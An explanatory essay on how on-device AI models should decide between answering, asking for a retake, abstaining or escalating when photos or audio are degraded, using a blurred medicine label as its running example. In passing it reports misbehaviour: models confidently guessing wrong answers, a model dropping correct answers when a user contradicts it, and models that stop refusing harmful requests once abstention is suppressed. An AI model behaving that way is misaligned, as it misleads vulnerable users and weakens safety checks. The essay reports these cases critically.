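# How small on-device AI models should behave when their inputs are degraded

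## What runs on the device and what can spoil its input

An on-device model is an AI model that runs on the user's own hardware, such as a phone or a pair of smart glasses. Most AI assistants instead send each request to a data center, where a much larger model writes the answer. Running the model locally keeps private data on the device, costs the developer nothing per request and doesn't require a network connection. But the model has to be small, because a phone has room for only a few billion weights, the numbers a model learns in training and uses to compute its answers.

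Many of these small models now accept photographs and sound as well as text, but the images and recordings people give them are often degraded, meaning they have lost information through blur, noise, poor light, compression or dropout. A model can still produce a fluent, confident answer from a degraded input, and an answer the input does not support is a hallucination. When no server is involved, the only checks on the answer are those the maker put on the device. Someone therefore has to decide in advance when the model should answer, ask for a better photo or recording, decline, or hand the case to a larger model or a person.

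### Phones and their models in late 2026

Both big phone platforms ship a model with the operating system and let apps share it. On Android the model is Gemini Nano. According to Google's *Overview of the ML Kit GenAI APIs*, apps can use it without a connection to describe images, transcribe speech, summarize or rewrite text and answer free-form prompts. In April 2026 Gemini Nano ran on more than 140 million devices, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemma 4 puts free agentic AI on your phone*. The newest version, Gemini Nano 4, builds on two small open models, Gemma 4 E2B and E4B, which take text, images and audio. Android Authority's *Want Google's smartest Gemini features?* (2026) counted only seven phones that had it at the end of August, all Pixel 11 models or recent Samsung foldables. An app that calls the same Android function on two phones may therefore get two different models,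 and the developer has to query the system to find out which one responded.

Apple announced its current generation of models in June 2026. AFM 3 Core has 3 billion weights and uses all of them for every request. AFM 3 Core Advanced has 20 billion weights, keeps them in flash storage, and copies only the 1 to 4 billion needed for each request into working memory (RAM). It runs on phones with 12 GB of RAM, according to MacStories' *The Third Generation of Apple's Foundation Models and AFM Core Advanced*. Apple's other supported devices use AFM 3 Core.

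RAM is the tightest limit, and an app can use only part of what a phone has. An engineer who builds such models wrote in Separate Concerns' *Mobile AI is different* (2026) that an app on an 8 GB phone can rely on only about 2 GB before the system shuts it down. According to the same post, the Pixel 11 Pro has less RAM than the Pixel 10 Pro. Artificial Analysis' *Mobile Device Benchmark Set Methodology* uses a looser limit, counting a model as phone-sized if it fits in 8 GB, including the memory needed to keep track of about 8,000 tokens (word fragments) of text. A model within that limit can still be too large to run alongside a camera app and a screen reader on a mid-range phone.

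A model's size in bytes is its number of weights times the bits per weight, divided by eight. At 16 bits, the usual format after training, 3 billion weights take 6 GB. At 4.5 bits they take about 1.7 GB. The extra half bit is there because "4-bit" formats usually store weights in small blocks, each with its own scale factor, and one 16-bit factor for 32 weights adds half a bit per weight. Apple's 20-billion-weight model would take about 11 GB at 4.5 bits, nearly all the RAM of a 12 GB phone, which explains why it uses flash storage.

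| Model | 16 bits | 4-bit format | Mobile format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights, calculated | 6 GB | 1.7 GB | – |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 11.4 GB | 2.9 GB | 1.1 GB |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 17.9 GB | 4.5 GB | 2.5 GB |

Google's memory figures for Gemma include a 20 percent allowance for overhead but exclude the memory for the conversation, which grows with every token. The figures look large for models with "2B" and "4B" in their names because those numbers don't count big lookup tables that the models store but barely compute with.

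### Quantization and distillation

Quantization means rounding each weight so that it can be stored in fewer bits. With 2 bits there are only four possible values. Apple (2025) used −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 for its previous on-device model, each multiplied by a scale factor. If the scale is 0.2, every weight becomes −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 or 0.3, so 0.17 is rounded to 0.1 and 0.23 to 0.3. Developers can round a finished model, which is quick, or simulate the rounding during training so that the other weights are adjusted to compensate. Apple and Google both use the second method, called quantization-aware training, for their phone models. Apple's 2-bit version scored 64.4 on a general-knowledge test, against 67.8 at 16 bits, but such scores don't show whether the model still declines the same questions. It therefore helps to call each shippable version of a model a build, defined by its weights,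 its number format and the software that runs it, so that the same model at 4 bits and at 2 bits counts as two builds.

Distillation trains a small model, the student, to imitate the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. In ordinary training, a model predicts the next word in a text and learns from the one word that actually followed. In distillation, the student learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to the possible next words. After "take 5", the teacher might put 90 percent on "mg", 8 percent on "ml" and the rest on other words, and the student learns to reproduce these probabilities. A variant that takes less compute trains the student on text the teacher wrote. Apple used distillation for the last tenth of its 2025 model's basic training, about 1.4 trillion tokens. The 2026 models were distilled from Google's Gemini models, according to *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices*.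 Unlike quantization, distillation produces a new network, and a student with fewer weights cannot hold everything its teacher does.

Both methods start from a larger or higher-precision model, called the full model here. A phone model often has two full models. Apple's 2-bit model from 2025, for example, has both a 16-bit version of itself and a teacher. Comparing the 2-bit model with the 16-bit version will not show what was lost between the teacher and the student.

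### A medicine label, read offline

A blind woman is away from home with no signal. She photographs the label on a bottle of tablets and asks her phone to read out the dose. The dose on the label is 0.5 mg, but the photo is slightly blurred and the decimal point is lost, so "5 mg" is a plausible reading, though it is ten times the correct dose. She cannot see the blur or check the answer against the bottle, and nobody else will see the exchange.

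*Quality of images showing medication packaging from individuals with vision impairments* (Davis, Xie and Gurari, 2020) examined photos that people with impaired vision had taken of medicine packages. Only 46 percent of 265 photos were legible, according to *It's trained by non-disabled people* (Garg, Morgan and colleagues, 2025). Garg and colleagues also surveyed 86 blind and low-vision users of AI tools. More than half used AI alone, with no human helper, when privacy mattered most, and many said that taking a good photo was still the hardest part. Nearly all of the roughly 100 people who answered the American Foundation for the Blind's *Access to Drug Labels Survey* described serious consequences of being unable to read medicine information, including illness and hospital stays. The survey is old and its respondents were recruited because they had had trouble, so it shows that the harm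 happens but not how often.

Jayaraman built an Android tool that reads photographed prescriptions without a network connection (*Where Does an On-Device Prescription Reader Lose Medications?*, 2026). Its current version uses a vision-language model (one that takes an image and text and answers in text) with 2 billion weights in a 4-bit format. It needs about 1.9 GB of memory and 61 seconds per photo on a mid-range Samsung phone, and it prompts the user for a new photo when its confidence in the text is low. It was tested on 15 made-up prescriptions, all handwritten by one person, so the accuracy figures are weak evidence of how it would perform in real pharmacies. The memory and time figures are a fair indication of what a cheap phone can do.

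### Where the damage arises

Some damage happens at capture, when the hand shakes, the focus is off, the room is dark, or a television is on behind the speaker. Garg and colleagues tested four vision-language models on 1,859 product photos taken by blind people. The best model got 98 percent right when the photo had no flaws, 75 percent when it had some, and 69 percent when it had several at once. These were large models, and the best was a server model from 2025, so large models have trouble with bad photos too. The flaws included poor framing, which is a slightly different problem because a photo can be sharp and still show the wrong side of the bottle. For the woman with the tablets, the effect is the same, since the dose is not in the picture.

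Software can also damage a photo that was good enough when it was taken. Small models shrink images before processing them. Apple's 2025 model reduced each photo to 672 by 672 pixels in its normal mode and to 224 by 224 in a rapid mode, which Apple recommends only for tasks that need a general impression. If a photo is 4,000 pixels on a side and the digits of the dose are 60 pixels tall, the digits shrink to 10 pixels in the normal mode and to about 3 in the rapid one, which is too small for a decimal point to survive. A third, high-resolution mode cuts the image into tiles and leaves the digits at about 20 pixels, but takes longer. JPEG compression can do further damage because its artifacts are worst around sharp edges, such as those of printed characters.

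Software bugs can also spoil a model's input. An earlier version of Jayaraman's tool cropped each line of text with an upright rectangle. If a handwritten line sloped, the crop was mostly empty paper, and the text recognizer could read it as blank. With tilted rectangles, the tool could recover 34 of 45 handwritten drug names, up from 14 on the same photos.

Data can also be lost in transmission or when a sensor fails. Smart glasses and earbuds send their data to the phone over a wireless link, and some of it goes missing. *MultiBench* (2021), a test suite for models that combine several kinds of input, simulates this by deleting runs of time steps from a recording. Dropout is easy to miss because the rest of the recording can sound clean. If a gap removes the "not" from "do not take with alcohol", the result is a clear sentence with the opposite meaning.

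The right remedy depends on where the damage arose. Asking the user for a new photo or recording, called a retake request, makes sense if her hand shook. It won't help if the software step that shrinks the image, or a cropping bug, will spoil the next photo in the same way. A user who has retaken a photo three times as instructed will reasonably conclude that she is at fault.

### What a server normally adds

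A company that runs its model on a server usually adds input and output filters, logs, a larger model for hard cases, and a way to fix mistakes quickly for everyone. Of these, only the larger model strictly needs a connection when the user asks a question.

Safety filters can run on the phone, so if an on-device assistant has none, its developer left them out. Zhang and Couque (2024), in *An introduction to privacy and safety for Gemini Nano*, describe how Android's AICore service, which runs the model, checks both the prompt and the result against filters before the app receives anything. Apple builds similar guardrails into the framework it offers developers. Nakka, Dani and Saxena (2024), in *Is On-Device AI Broken and Exploitable?*, loaded open models into a bare chat app on a phone, and two of them answered plainly harmful requests without any trickery. An app maker who downloads an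 open model gets only the weights and has to add the filtering, perhaps with a guard model, a separate small model that screens for harmful content. These filters would not help with the tablets, however, because "take 5 mg" doesn't look like harmful content.

Makers also choose whether to keep logs. AICore keeps no record of inputs or outputs once it has handled a request, which protects privacy but means that nobody can go back and find the misread label. A phone could store a record and send it later with the user's consent. A connection does not guarantee logs either, since Apple promises that its own servers never store user data. Google is moving further in the same direction with a sealed environment for on-device AI. *Android's Next-Gen Enclave for On-Device AI* (Ang and Jiang, 2026) describes it as designed to let only the final answer out. Makers can use feedback from users in place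 of logs, but users who never learn that the dose was wrong can't report it.

The larger model is unavailable offline, since Apple's biggest models run only on servers. Without a signal, the phone can at best save the question for later or suggest that the user ask a person.

For quick fixes, Apple keeps an overrides list, to which it can add terms that need special handling while it works on a better model. A slur in a prompt might then trigger a warning. The list can work offline, but updating it requires a connection. A change on a server reaches everyone at once, while a phone keeps its old list and weights until it next connects and updates. The maker must also have provided a way to send such fixes.

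### Abstention and refusal

A model abstains when it declines because the evidence or its knowledge is insufficient, and it refuses when it declines because doing what the user asks would be harmful. The two look alike on the screen. If the phone replies "I can't make out the number in front of mg", it is abstaining. If someone asks how many of the tablets it would take to poison a relative and the phone will not say, it is refusing, and it would refuse even if the photo were sharp. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction.

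The survey *Know Your Limits* (2024) uses "abstention" for any declined answer, including one declined because of possible harm, so a published abstention rate can combine refusals over harm with refusals for other reasons. *AbstentionBench* (2025), which tests whether models decline when they should, accepts as abstention "I don't know", an expression of strong uncertainty, or a reply that points out what is wrong with the question. A straight answer with no real caveat, such as "the dose is 5 mg", does not count, however hard the photo was to read.

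A model that abstains too little gives the woman a wrong dose, and one that declines to read a legible label (over-abstention) is no use to her. Changing how often a model refuses harmful requests fixes neither problem, but abstention and refusal are connected inside the model. Lim and colleagues looked for a shared pattern in the internal activity of three models when they faced harmless questions with no good answer, such as questions about facts missing from a text. When they pushed the models' activity away from that pattern, the models abstained less, as expected, but also stopped refusing between 72 and 100 percent of a set of harmful requests. The models had 8 to 12 billion weights, somewhat more than most phones run, and direct tampering with a model's activity is cruder than ordinary retraining. Still, a developer who trains a phone model to say "I can't read that" less often has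 good reason to check afterwards whether it has also stopped declining other requests.

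## Choosing between answering, asking again, abstaining and escalating

The phone should choose between answering, asking for a retake, abstaining and escalating (passing the case to a larger model or a person, which many papers call deferral) based on how likely the model is to be right and how much harm or inconvenience each outcome would cause the user. A developer can work out most of this on paper before choosing a model.

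### Chow's rule

Start with a phone that can only answer or abstain. Let a right answer cost nothing, a wrong answer cost W and an abstention cost A. If the model is right with probability p, answering costs (1 − p) × W on average, while abstaining always costs A. Answering is cheaper when (1 − p) × W is less than A, which is the same as

p > 1 − A/W

C. K. Chow published this reject rule in 1970. Suppose a wrong dose does the woman with the tablets 20 units of harm and an abstention does her 4. These numbers are invented, and the choice of unit doesn't matter because the rule uses only their ratio. The threshold is 1 − 4/20, so the phone should read out the dose only if its reading is more than 80 percent likely to be right. A developer who finds it awkward to put a number on harm can ask users how many times they would put up with "I can't read this" to avoid one wrong dose, which in this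 example would be five.

The phone only needs to estimate p well enough to tell which side of the threshold it is on, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out. With a threshold of 80 percent, 88 and 96 percent lead to the same decision. For a yes-or-no question, the better of the two guesses is right at least half the time, so abstaining is worthwhile only if its penalty is less than half the penalty for an error. *Answer or Abstain* (2026) also gives this condition.

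Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, apply the same reasoning to test scoring. If a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points, answering scores better on average than abstaining when p is above L/(1 + L). A penalty of 4 gives the 80 percent threshold again. Most popular tests have no penalty, so the threshold is zero and guessing always scores better on average than abstaining. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher than GPT-5-mini, although o4-mini was wrong more than three quarters of the time and GPT-5-mini avoided many errors by abstaining. A developer who chooses an on-device model by its accuracy score may well end up with one that guesses.

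### Coverage and selective risk

Coverage is the share of cases the model answers. Selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Suppose a model reads 100 photos of labels and gives a confidence for each reading. It gets 45 of 50 right at 95 percent confidence, 21 of 30 at 85 percent, and 10 of 20 at 60 percent. The table shows how coverage and selective risk change as the developer raises the confidence threshold for answering.

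| Photos answered | Coverage | Wrong answers | Selective risk | Total cost if an error costs 20 | Total cost if an error costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 24 | 24% | 480 | 2,400 |
| Confidence 85% or higher | 80% | 14 | 17.5% | 360 | 1,480 |
| Confidence 95% only | 50% | 5 | 10% | 300 | 700 |
| None | 0% | 0 | undefined | 400 | 400 |

Plotting selective risk against coverage for every threshold gives the risk–coverage curve. The two numbers have to be read together, because a model that answers only the easiest photo in a hundred has very low selective risk but is useless. The best point on the curve depends on the costs. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) describes Chow's result that the slope of a closely related curve, which plots errors against rejections, equals the rejection threshold. The developer should keep letting more photos through until the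 model would be wrong on more than A/W of the next ones, which is 20 percent here. The model is wrong on 30 percent of the middle group, so the developer should stop before that group.

A better confidence estimate can raise coverage and lower selective risk at the same time. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained a separate component to check the answers of Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion weights. Compared with filtering by the model's own corrected confidence, the component raised coverage on trivia questions from 20.2 to 30.9 percent and lowered selective risk from 23.0 to 14.5 percent. On a second set of questions, however, it did worse than abstaining on every question. As the first row of the table shows, a model can be right on most photos and still leave its users worse off than one that never answers.

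### Calibration

Chow's rule requires a probability, but the phone has only a confidence score. In the example, a developer who applied the 80 percent threshold to that score would answer 80 photos at a total cost of 360. But answers marked 85 percent were right only 70 percent of the time, so the phone should have declined to give them, which would have lowered the total cost to 300. Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (Huang, 2026) uses reliability diagrams, which plot accuracy against confidence, to show that standard neural networks are typically overconfident.

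The usual summary figure is expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, sort the answers into groups (bins) by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. For the 100 photos, the gaps are 5, 15 and 10 percentage points, so ECE is 0.5 × 5 + 0.3 × 15 + 0.2 × 10 = 9 points, or 0.09.

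A low ECE doesn't show that a model is fit for the job. The model got 76 of the 100 photos right, so if it had given every photo a confidence of 76 percent, its ECE would be zero. Those scores would not separate correct readings from wrong ones, and with an 80 percent threshold the model would never answer. ECE also counts gaps that change no decision. In the example, only the gap in the middle bin did harm, because the other two bins were already on the right side of the threshold. The developer can fix the middle bin by measuring accuracy on labeled photos and replacing the 85 percent confidence with the measured 70 percent. This changes the decision but not the ranking of the photos, so the risk–coverage curve stays the same.

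A small model's stated confidence can be much higher than its accuracy. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including Gemma-3n-E4B, a small model from an earlier Gemma generation. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, its stated confidence averaged 87.5 percent and its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.846, which implies that about 3 percent of its answers were right. Reading a label is much easier than answering those questions, so this is close to a worst case, but a badly degraded photo can also make an easy question impossible for the model to answer.

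### Why the threshold belongs outside the model

Stating in the prompt how much worse a wrong answer is than an abstention may have little effect on when a small model abstains. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested this approach on open models with 3 to 8 billion weights, about the size that phones run. Adding a line that told the model to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20 to 91 percent. With that line in place, raising the stated confidence threshold for answering from 50 to 90 percent lowered abstention by less than one percentage point, when it should have raised it.

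Wang and colleagues found much the same when they varied the stated penalty for an error from 0.1 to 100. The wording of the instruction can also matter a great deal. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the researchers told Gemma 3 27B to answer only above a given confidence, and it abstained on fewer than 5 percent of questions until the threshold reached 80 percent. They tried 20 rewordings before settling on one that worked well. Larger models do better. The four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but at the higher penalties all four still scored worse than if they had always abstained. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes a training method meant to make models follow such thresholds directly, so the weakness may not be permanent.

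For a phone-sized model today, it is safer to have the model answer and a separate component, the gate, compare an estimate of p with the threshold. The estimate can come from the model's word probabilities, a follow-up question or a trained checker. When Wang and colleagues applied the rule outside the model to Gemma-3n-E4B's answers, the model's score under high penalties rose from −0.86 to −0.30. This was still below the 0 it would have scored by always abstaining, because its confidence figures were so wrong.

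A gate is also limited by the data used to calibrate it. Moon calibrated a gate on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another set at a threshold of 75 percent. It answered 29 percent of the questions and did worse than always abstaining. A gate calibrated on sharp photos could fail in the same way on blurred ones.

### Retakes and escalation for the medicine label

The phone usually has more options than answering and abstaining. Suppose that asking the woman for a new photo costs 1 in time and effort and that she gets a usable photo 70 percent of the time. With a usable photo the model is right 95 percent of the time. Otherwise it abstains. The expected cost of the retake request is

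1 + 0.7 × 0.05 × 20 + 0.3 × 4 = 2.9

This is less than the penalty of 4 for abstaining, so asking for a retake is now the best alternative to answering. The confidence threshold for answering rises to 1 − 2.9/20, or 85.5 percent. A reading with 82 percent confidence was good enough when the only alternative was to abstain, but not when she can try again for a penalty of 1.

If she has a signal, the phone can also escalate by sending the photo to a larger model. Suppose the delay and lost privacy carry a penalty of 1.5, and the larger model is right 94 percent of the time. The expected penalty for escalating is then 1.5 + 0.06 × 20 = 2.7, slightly less than for a retake, so the threshold for answering at once rises to 86.5 percent.

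Now suppose an overdose of these tablets is so dangerous that a wrong answer carries a penalty of 100. The phone should then answer only if it is more than 96 percent likely to be right, and neither a retake nor the larger model gets it above that threshold. Even with a usable new photo, answering would carry an expected penalty of 0.05 × 100 = 5, so the phone would still do better to abstain, for a penalty of 4. Because the phone would abstain after either step, requesting a retake raises the total penalty to 1 + 4 = 5, and escalating raises it to 1.5 + 4 = 5.5.

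| Option | Cost if a wrong dose costs 20 | Cost if a wrong dose costs 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain at once | 4 | 4 |
| Ask for a retake | 2.9 | 5 |
| Escalate | 2.7 | 5.5 |
| Answer at once only if confidence is above | 86.5% (85.5% offline) | 96% |

With these numbers, escalation has the lowest penalty of the alternatives to answering when the penalty for a wrong dose is below 28. Between 28 and about 51, a retake has the lowest penalty. Above that, the phone should abstain at once and send her to a pharmacist.

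That last result depends on treating every usable photo as 95 percent reliable. If the gate can instead distinguish the half that are 99 percent reliable from the half that are 91 percent reliable, the average is still 95 percent, but the phone can treat the two halves differently. It can answer on the first half, with an expected loss of 1 each, and abstain on the second, with a loss of 4 each. The average loss on usable photos is then 2.5, so asking for a retake has an expected loss of 1 + 0.7 × 2.5 + 0.3 × 4 = 3.95, just less than the 4 for abstaining. A confidence estimate that better separates more reliable photos from less reliable ones can therefore make it worth asking again.

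When the penalty for a wrong dose is 20, asking for a retake is better than abstaining only if the retake succeeds more than a third of the time. A first retake with an instruction such as "hold the phone further away" may well succeed that often. After two failures the chance of success is probably lower, and the phone should stop asking.

Sometimes the photo is fine but the question is unclear. If two bottles are in view, for instance, the phone should ask which one the user means. Models seldom do this without training. Jian, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Ask*, gave GPT-4o a mix of ambiguous and clear questions about images, and it asked for clarification on only 44 percent of the ambiguous ones. They then trained a model with 13 billion weights to ask. It did so on 54 percent of the ambiguous questions, and 94 percent of its requests for clarification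 were warranted. Asking raised its accuracy score on ambiguous questions from 31.6 to 37.9. However, GPT-4 played the user in this test and gave reliable yes-or-no replies, which real users may not do.

### Partial answers, hedges and actions

The phone can apply the rule to each part of a label separately. If its confidence is 99 percent for the drug's name, 95 percent for "twice a day" and 60 percent for the dose, it can read out the name and schedule and say that it can't read the dose, which is often the most useful reply. Each part must make sense on its own, though, so the phone should not read out a warning whose "not" is illegible.

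A hedged answer gives the doubtful reading with a warning, such as "It looks like 5 mg, but there may be a decimal point I can't see." Its value depends on what the user can do next. Suppose the warning adds a loss of 1 in time and worry, and prompts half of the users who would have taken a wrong dose to check the bottle and find the error. The expected loss from the hedged answer is then 1 + (1 − p) × 10. With the original losses and no chance of a retake, it beats both a plain answer and an abstention when p is between 70 and 90 percent. The woman with the tablets cannot check the bottle, so the warning would worry her without preventing an error, and the phone should ask for a retake or abstain.

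Hedged replies are also harder for software to act on. When Moon gave models a scoring rule without telling them how to phrase an abstention, 12.7 percent of replies abstained in the first sentence, while another 7.7 percent counted as abstentions only when a grader judged the whole reply. An app that looks for "I don't know" at the start would have missed the second group. A separate field, passed from the gate to the app, that marks the case as answered, partly answered or declined is more reliable.

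A model should need a higher confidence threshold to act than to give information, because users can't always undo an action. A phone that reads out the wrong opening hours for a restaurant may cause a wasted trip, but if it enters the wrong dose in an automatic pill dispenser, the error repeats every day until somebody notices. The same model can use one threshold for reading text aloud and a stricter one for acting on it. Which threshold applies also depends on the user. Reading a dose aloud to someone who can't check it and is about to swallow the tablets is close to an irreversible action, so it needs the stricter threshold.

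### What it costs to abstain too often

Developers can easily set A too low, because an abstention looks as if nothing happened, but the user still needs the dose. If the woman would otherwise rely on her memory and be wrong 30 percent of the time, A should be at least 0.3 × 20 = 6. Raising A to 6 lowers the threshold for answering from 80 to 70 percent.

Google Health found that abstention caused problems when it tried out an eye-screening model in Thailand. The country had about 4.5 million diabetes patients and 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photographed the back of the patient's eye to check for diabetic retinopathy, a complication that can cause blindness, and a specialist's reading could take up to ten weeks. The model could in principle give a result in ten minutes. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues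 observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics that used the model.

Google's diabetic blindness model did not grade photos below a set quality. It rejected more than a fifth of all photos, partly because nurses often worked in poor light and saw dozens of patients an hour, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Patients with rejected photos had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for those who had no car or couldn't easily take time off work. Nurses spent time retaking and editing photos, some of which they believed showed healthy eyes. Retakes were slow because each upload to the server took 60 to 90 seconds, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*. Running the same model on the device would have removed the upload delay, but it would still have rejected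 the photos.

Some evidence supports the quality threshold. *Deep Learning vs. Human Graders for Classifying Severity Levels of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2018) compared an algorithm with human graders on about 30,000 photos from the Thai national program. Adjudicators reviewed 603 photos that the algorithm had rejected and a regional grader had accepted, and they agreed with the algorithm on 547. Patients with ungradable photos are also more likely to be ill. *Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers* cites a figure of about half with significant eye disease, so passing such photos as healthy would have been dangerous. The algorithm in the 2018 study rejected about 11 percent of photos as ungradable for retinopathy, roughly half the rate in the clinics, which shows how much a rejection rate can change in the field.

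The more promising fix was to reduce the burden of each rejection. Beede (2020), *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, reports that the team changed the protocol so that eye specialists first reviewed ungradable photos alongside the patient's records, and only patients who needed the trip then had to make it. This lowered A in the rule without changing the quality threshold.

Some later accounts of the episode are harsher, and *A “Do No Harm” Novel Safety Checklist and Research Approach* cites it as a case of AI reducing the quality of care. Observation and interviews can show the burden on nurses and patients, but they can't establish the effect on patients' health. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) measured the model's accuracy at nine Thai sites. The model caught 91.4 percent of vision-threatening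 cases, compared with 84.8 percent for the specialists who checked the photos. The screening still referred 31.5 percent of the 7,651 patients, in some cases because their photos were ungradable.

### Who should set the costs

The argument for letting the maker choose the setting is that users see only one side of the trade-off. The woman with the tablets notices every abstention, but she may never learn that a dose was wrong. If she adjusted the setting based on her experience, she would probably make the model answer more often. The maker can measure error rates on thousands of test photos. A wrong answer can also hurt someone who didn't choose the setting, such as a child whose parent used the phone to read the label.

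The argument for letting the user decide is that a wrong answer harms some people more than others. Misreading a bottle does little harm to a sighted user who is holding it, but may do a great deal to a blind user alone at home. Kalai and colleagues make the same point about tasks, noting that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than misstating an elevator's capacity. Their earlier paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), calls it impractical to set penalties that match real harms, because those harms depend on the problem, the application and the user group.

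Makers often set the penalties for wrong answers and abstentions without meaning to. *TIAR* (2026) shows that a common training scheme, which rewards a right answer with 1, a wrong one with −1 and an abstention with 0, implies a confidence threshold of 50 percent for answering. With the penalties used for the tablets, a phone that followed this threshold would read out a dose at 60 percent confidence, even though the expected penalty would be 8, twice the penalty for abstaining. Once a threshold is trained into the weights, neither the app nor the user can easily change it.

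It makes sense for the maker to set the penalty for an error in each type of task, along with a minimum threshold, and for the user to adjust the penalty for abstaining within that limit. She might tell the phone that a friend is with her, which makes the penalty for abstaining small, or that she can't take another photo. If nobody can set a credible penalty for errors, the maker can cap the share of cases the model declines and minimize errors within that cap. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) takes a related approach.

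On phones, the maker's part falls mostly to the app developer, because Google and Apple can't know whether a given app will use their shared models to read menus or medicine labels.

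## What small models do with blurred, noisy and compressed images

To apply Chow's rule to degraded photos, a developer needs to know how often the model reads them correctly and whether its confidence drops as the photos get worse. Researchers have measured this for only a few models about small enough to run on a phone, mostly by degrading good photos in software. The best evidence on photos that were bad to begin with comes from blind people who used large models running on servers.

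### A half-billion-weight model and a quantized larger one

*Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (Erol, 2026) compared two open models. SmolVLM2-500M has half a billion weights stored at 16 bits each and takes about 1 GB of memory. Qwen2.5-VL-7B has about 7.6 billion weights at 4 bits each and takes about 4.5 GB, too much for most phone apps. Each model processed 4,000 samples. Half were everyday questions about photographs, taken from VQAv2, and half were photos from COCO Captions that the model had to describe in a short caption.

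The Qwen model got 55.6 percent right on VQAv2, and SmolVLM2 got 47.8 percent. Both scored above 90 percent on captions, but Erol accepted any caption that shared one content word with the reference. "A dog asleep on a sofa" would count as correct for a photo of a dog chasing a ball, so the caption scores are a poor measure of quality.

Erol then had GPT-4o sort 100 failures per model from each test by type.

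| Type of error | SmolVLM2, questions | Qwen, questions | SmolVLM2, captions | Qwen, captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object blindness: misses a prominent object | 19 | 15 | 41 | 16 |
| Semantic drift: right object, wrong detail | 50 | 28 | 47 | 77 |
| Prior bias: plausible for such a scene, wrong for this photo | 3 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong count or position | 19 | 24 | 8 | 3 |
| Other | 9 | 22 | 4 | 4 |

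In all four columns, the most common failure was getting the object right but a detail wrong, as when a phone finds the medicine label but misreads the dose. In captions, the smaller model was much more likely to miss a main object.

The labels are rough because GPT-4o assigned them from the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, without the photo. The scoring also penalized caution. When asked whether some boats were seaworthy, the Qwen model replied that it could not tell from the image alone. That was a reasonable answer, but it was marked wrong because the reference answer was "yes".

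### Confidence of 0.999, right or wrong

Erol took a model's confidence in an answer to be the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the n tokens it wrote:

confidence = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 gets a confidence of 0.71. On VQAv2, the Qwen model's confidence averaged 0.999 and was between 0.9 and 1 for all 2,000 answers, although 44.4 percent of them were wrong. A gate with a threshold of 80 or 90 percent would have shown the user every answer, including the wrong ones. The model's expected calibration error was 0.443, almost the same as its error rate.

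Erol suggests that short answers may partly explain these figures, but the model's confidence in its captions was nearly as high, at 0.998, even though most photos allow many good captions. The software may also contribute, because some libraries report probabilities after applying the sampling settings, which can push the probability of every chosen token close to 1. Erol's groups are also 0.1 wide, too coarse to show whether right answers scored slightly higher than wrong ones within the top group. A developer who sees such numbers should check the raw probabilities before discarding them.

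SmolVLM2's confidence was slightly more informative on VQAv2. The model was right on 72 percent of the 144 answers with a confidence of at least 0.9, and on 42 to 50 percent of the answers with a confidence between 0.4 and 0.9. A gate set at 0.9 would therefore have let through 7 percent of all answers, and 28 percent of those would have been wrong.

The same model was underconfident about captions. A confidence threshold of 0.6 would have let through 76 percent of its answers to questions but only 9 percent of its captions, even though 92 percent of the captions passed Erol's loose test. An app that answers questions and describes scenes would need a separate threshold for each task.

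### Negated questions

Erol took up to 100 items per test that both models had answered correctly and asked them further questions containing a negation, using undamaged photos. In one type of question, the models had to say whether it was true that something visible in the photo was *not* shown, so the correct answer was "no". SmolVLM2 got this right on 2 percent of VQAv2 items and no caption items, while the Qwen model got it right on 49 and 86 percent respectively. A blind user who asks her phone to confirm that a label carries no warning about alcohol might get a "yes" from the smaller model even with the warning in plain view.

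The reason SmolVLM2 failed is less clear. Erol included no matching questions whose correct answer was "yes", so a model that always says yes would have failed as badly as one that overlooks the "not". Some of the VQAv2 questions probably also made little sense, because Erol inserted the model's earlier answer into them, and VQAv2 answers include "yes" and "6".

Across the four kinds of negated question, SmolVLM2 scored 66.8 percent and the Qwen model 79.2 percent. Nearly all of the gap came from the caption items. On VQAv2 the gap was 4.5 points, which could be chance. SmolVLM2 did far better than the Qwen model when asked to name something absent from the photo (99 percent against 56 percent).

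In one kind of question, the user told the model that its correct answer was wrong and asked for the right one. Any reply with a different substantial word counted as a success. A model could therefore pass by abandoning a correct answer as soon as the user contradicted it, which would be a fault in a phone that reads out doses.

### Three photos out of a hundred

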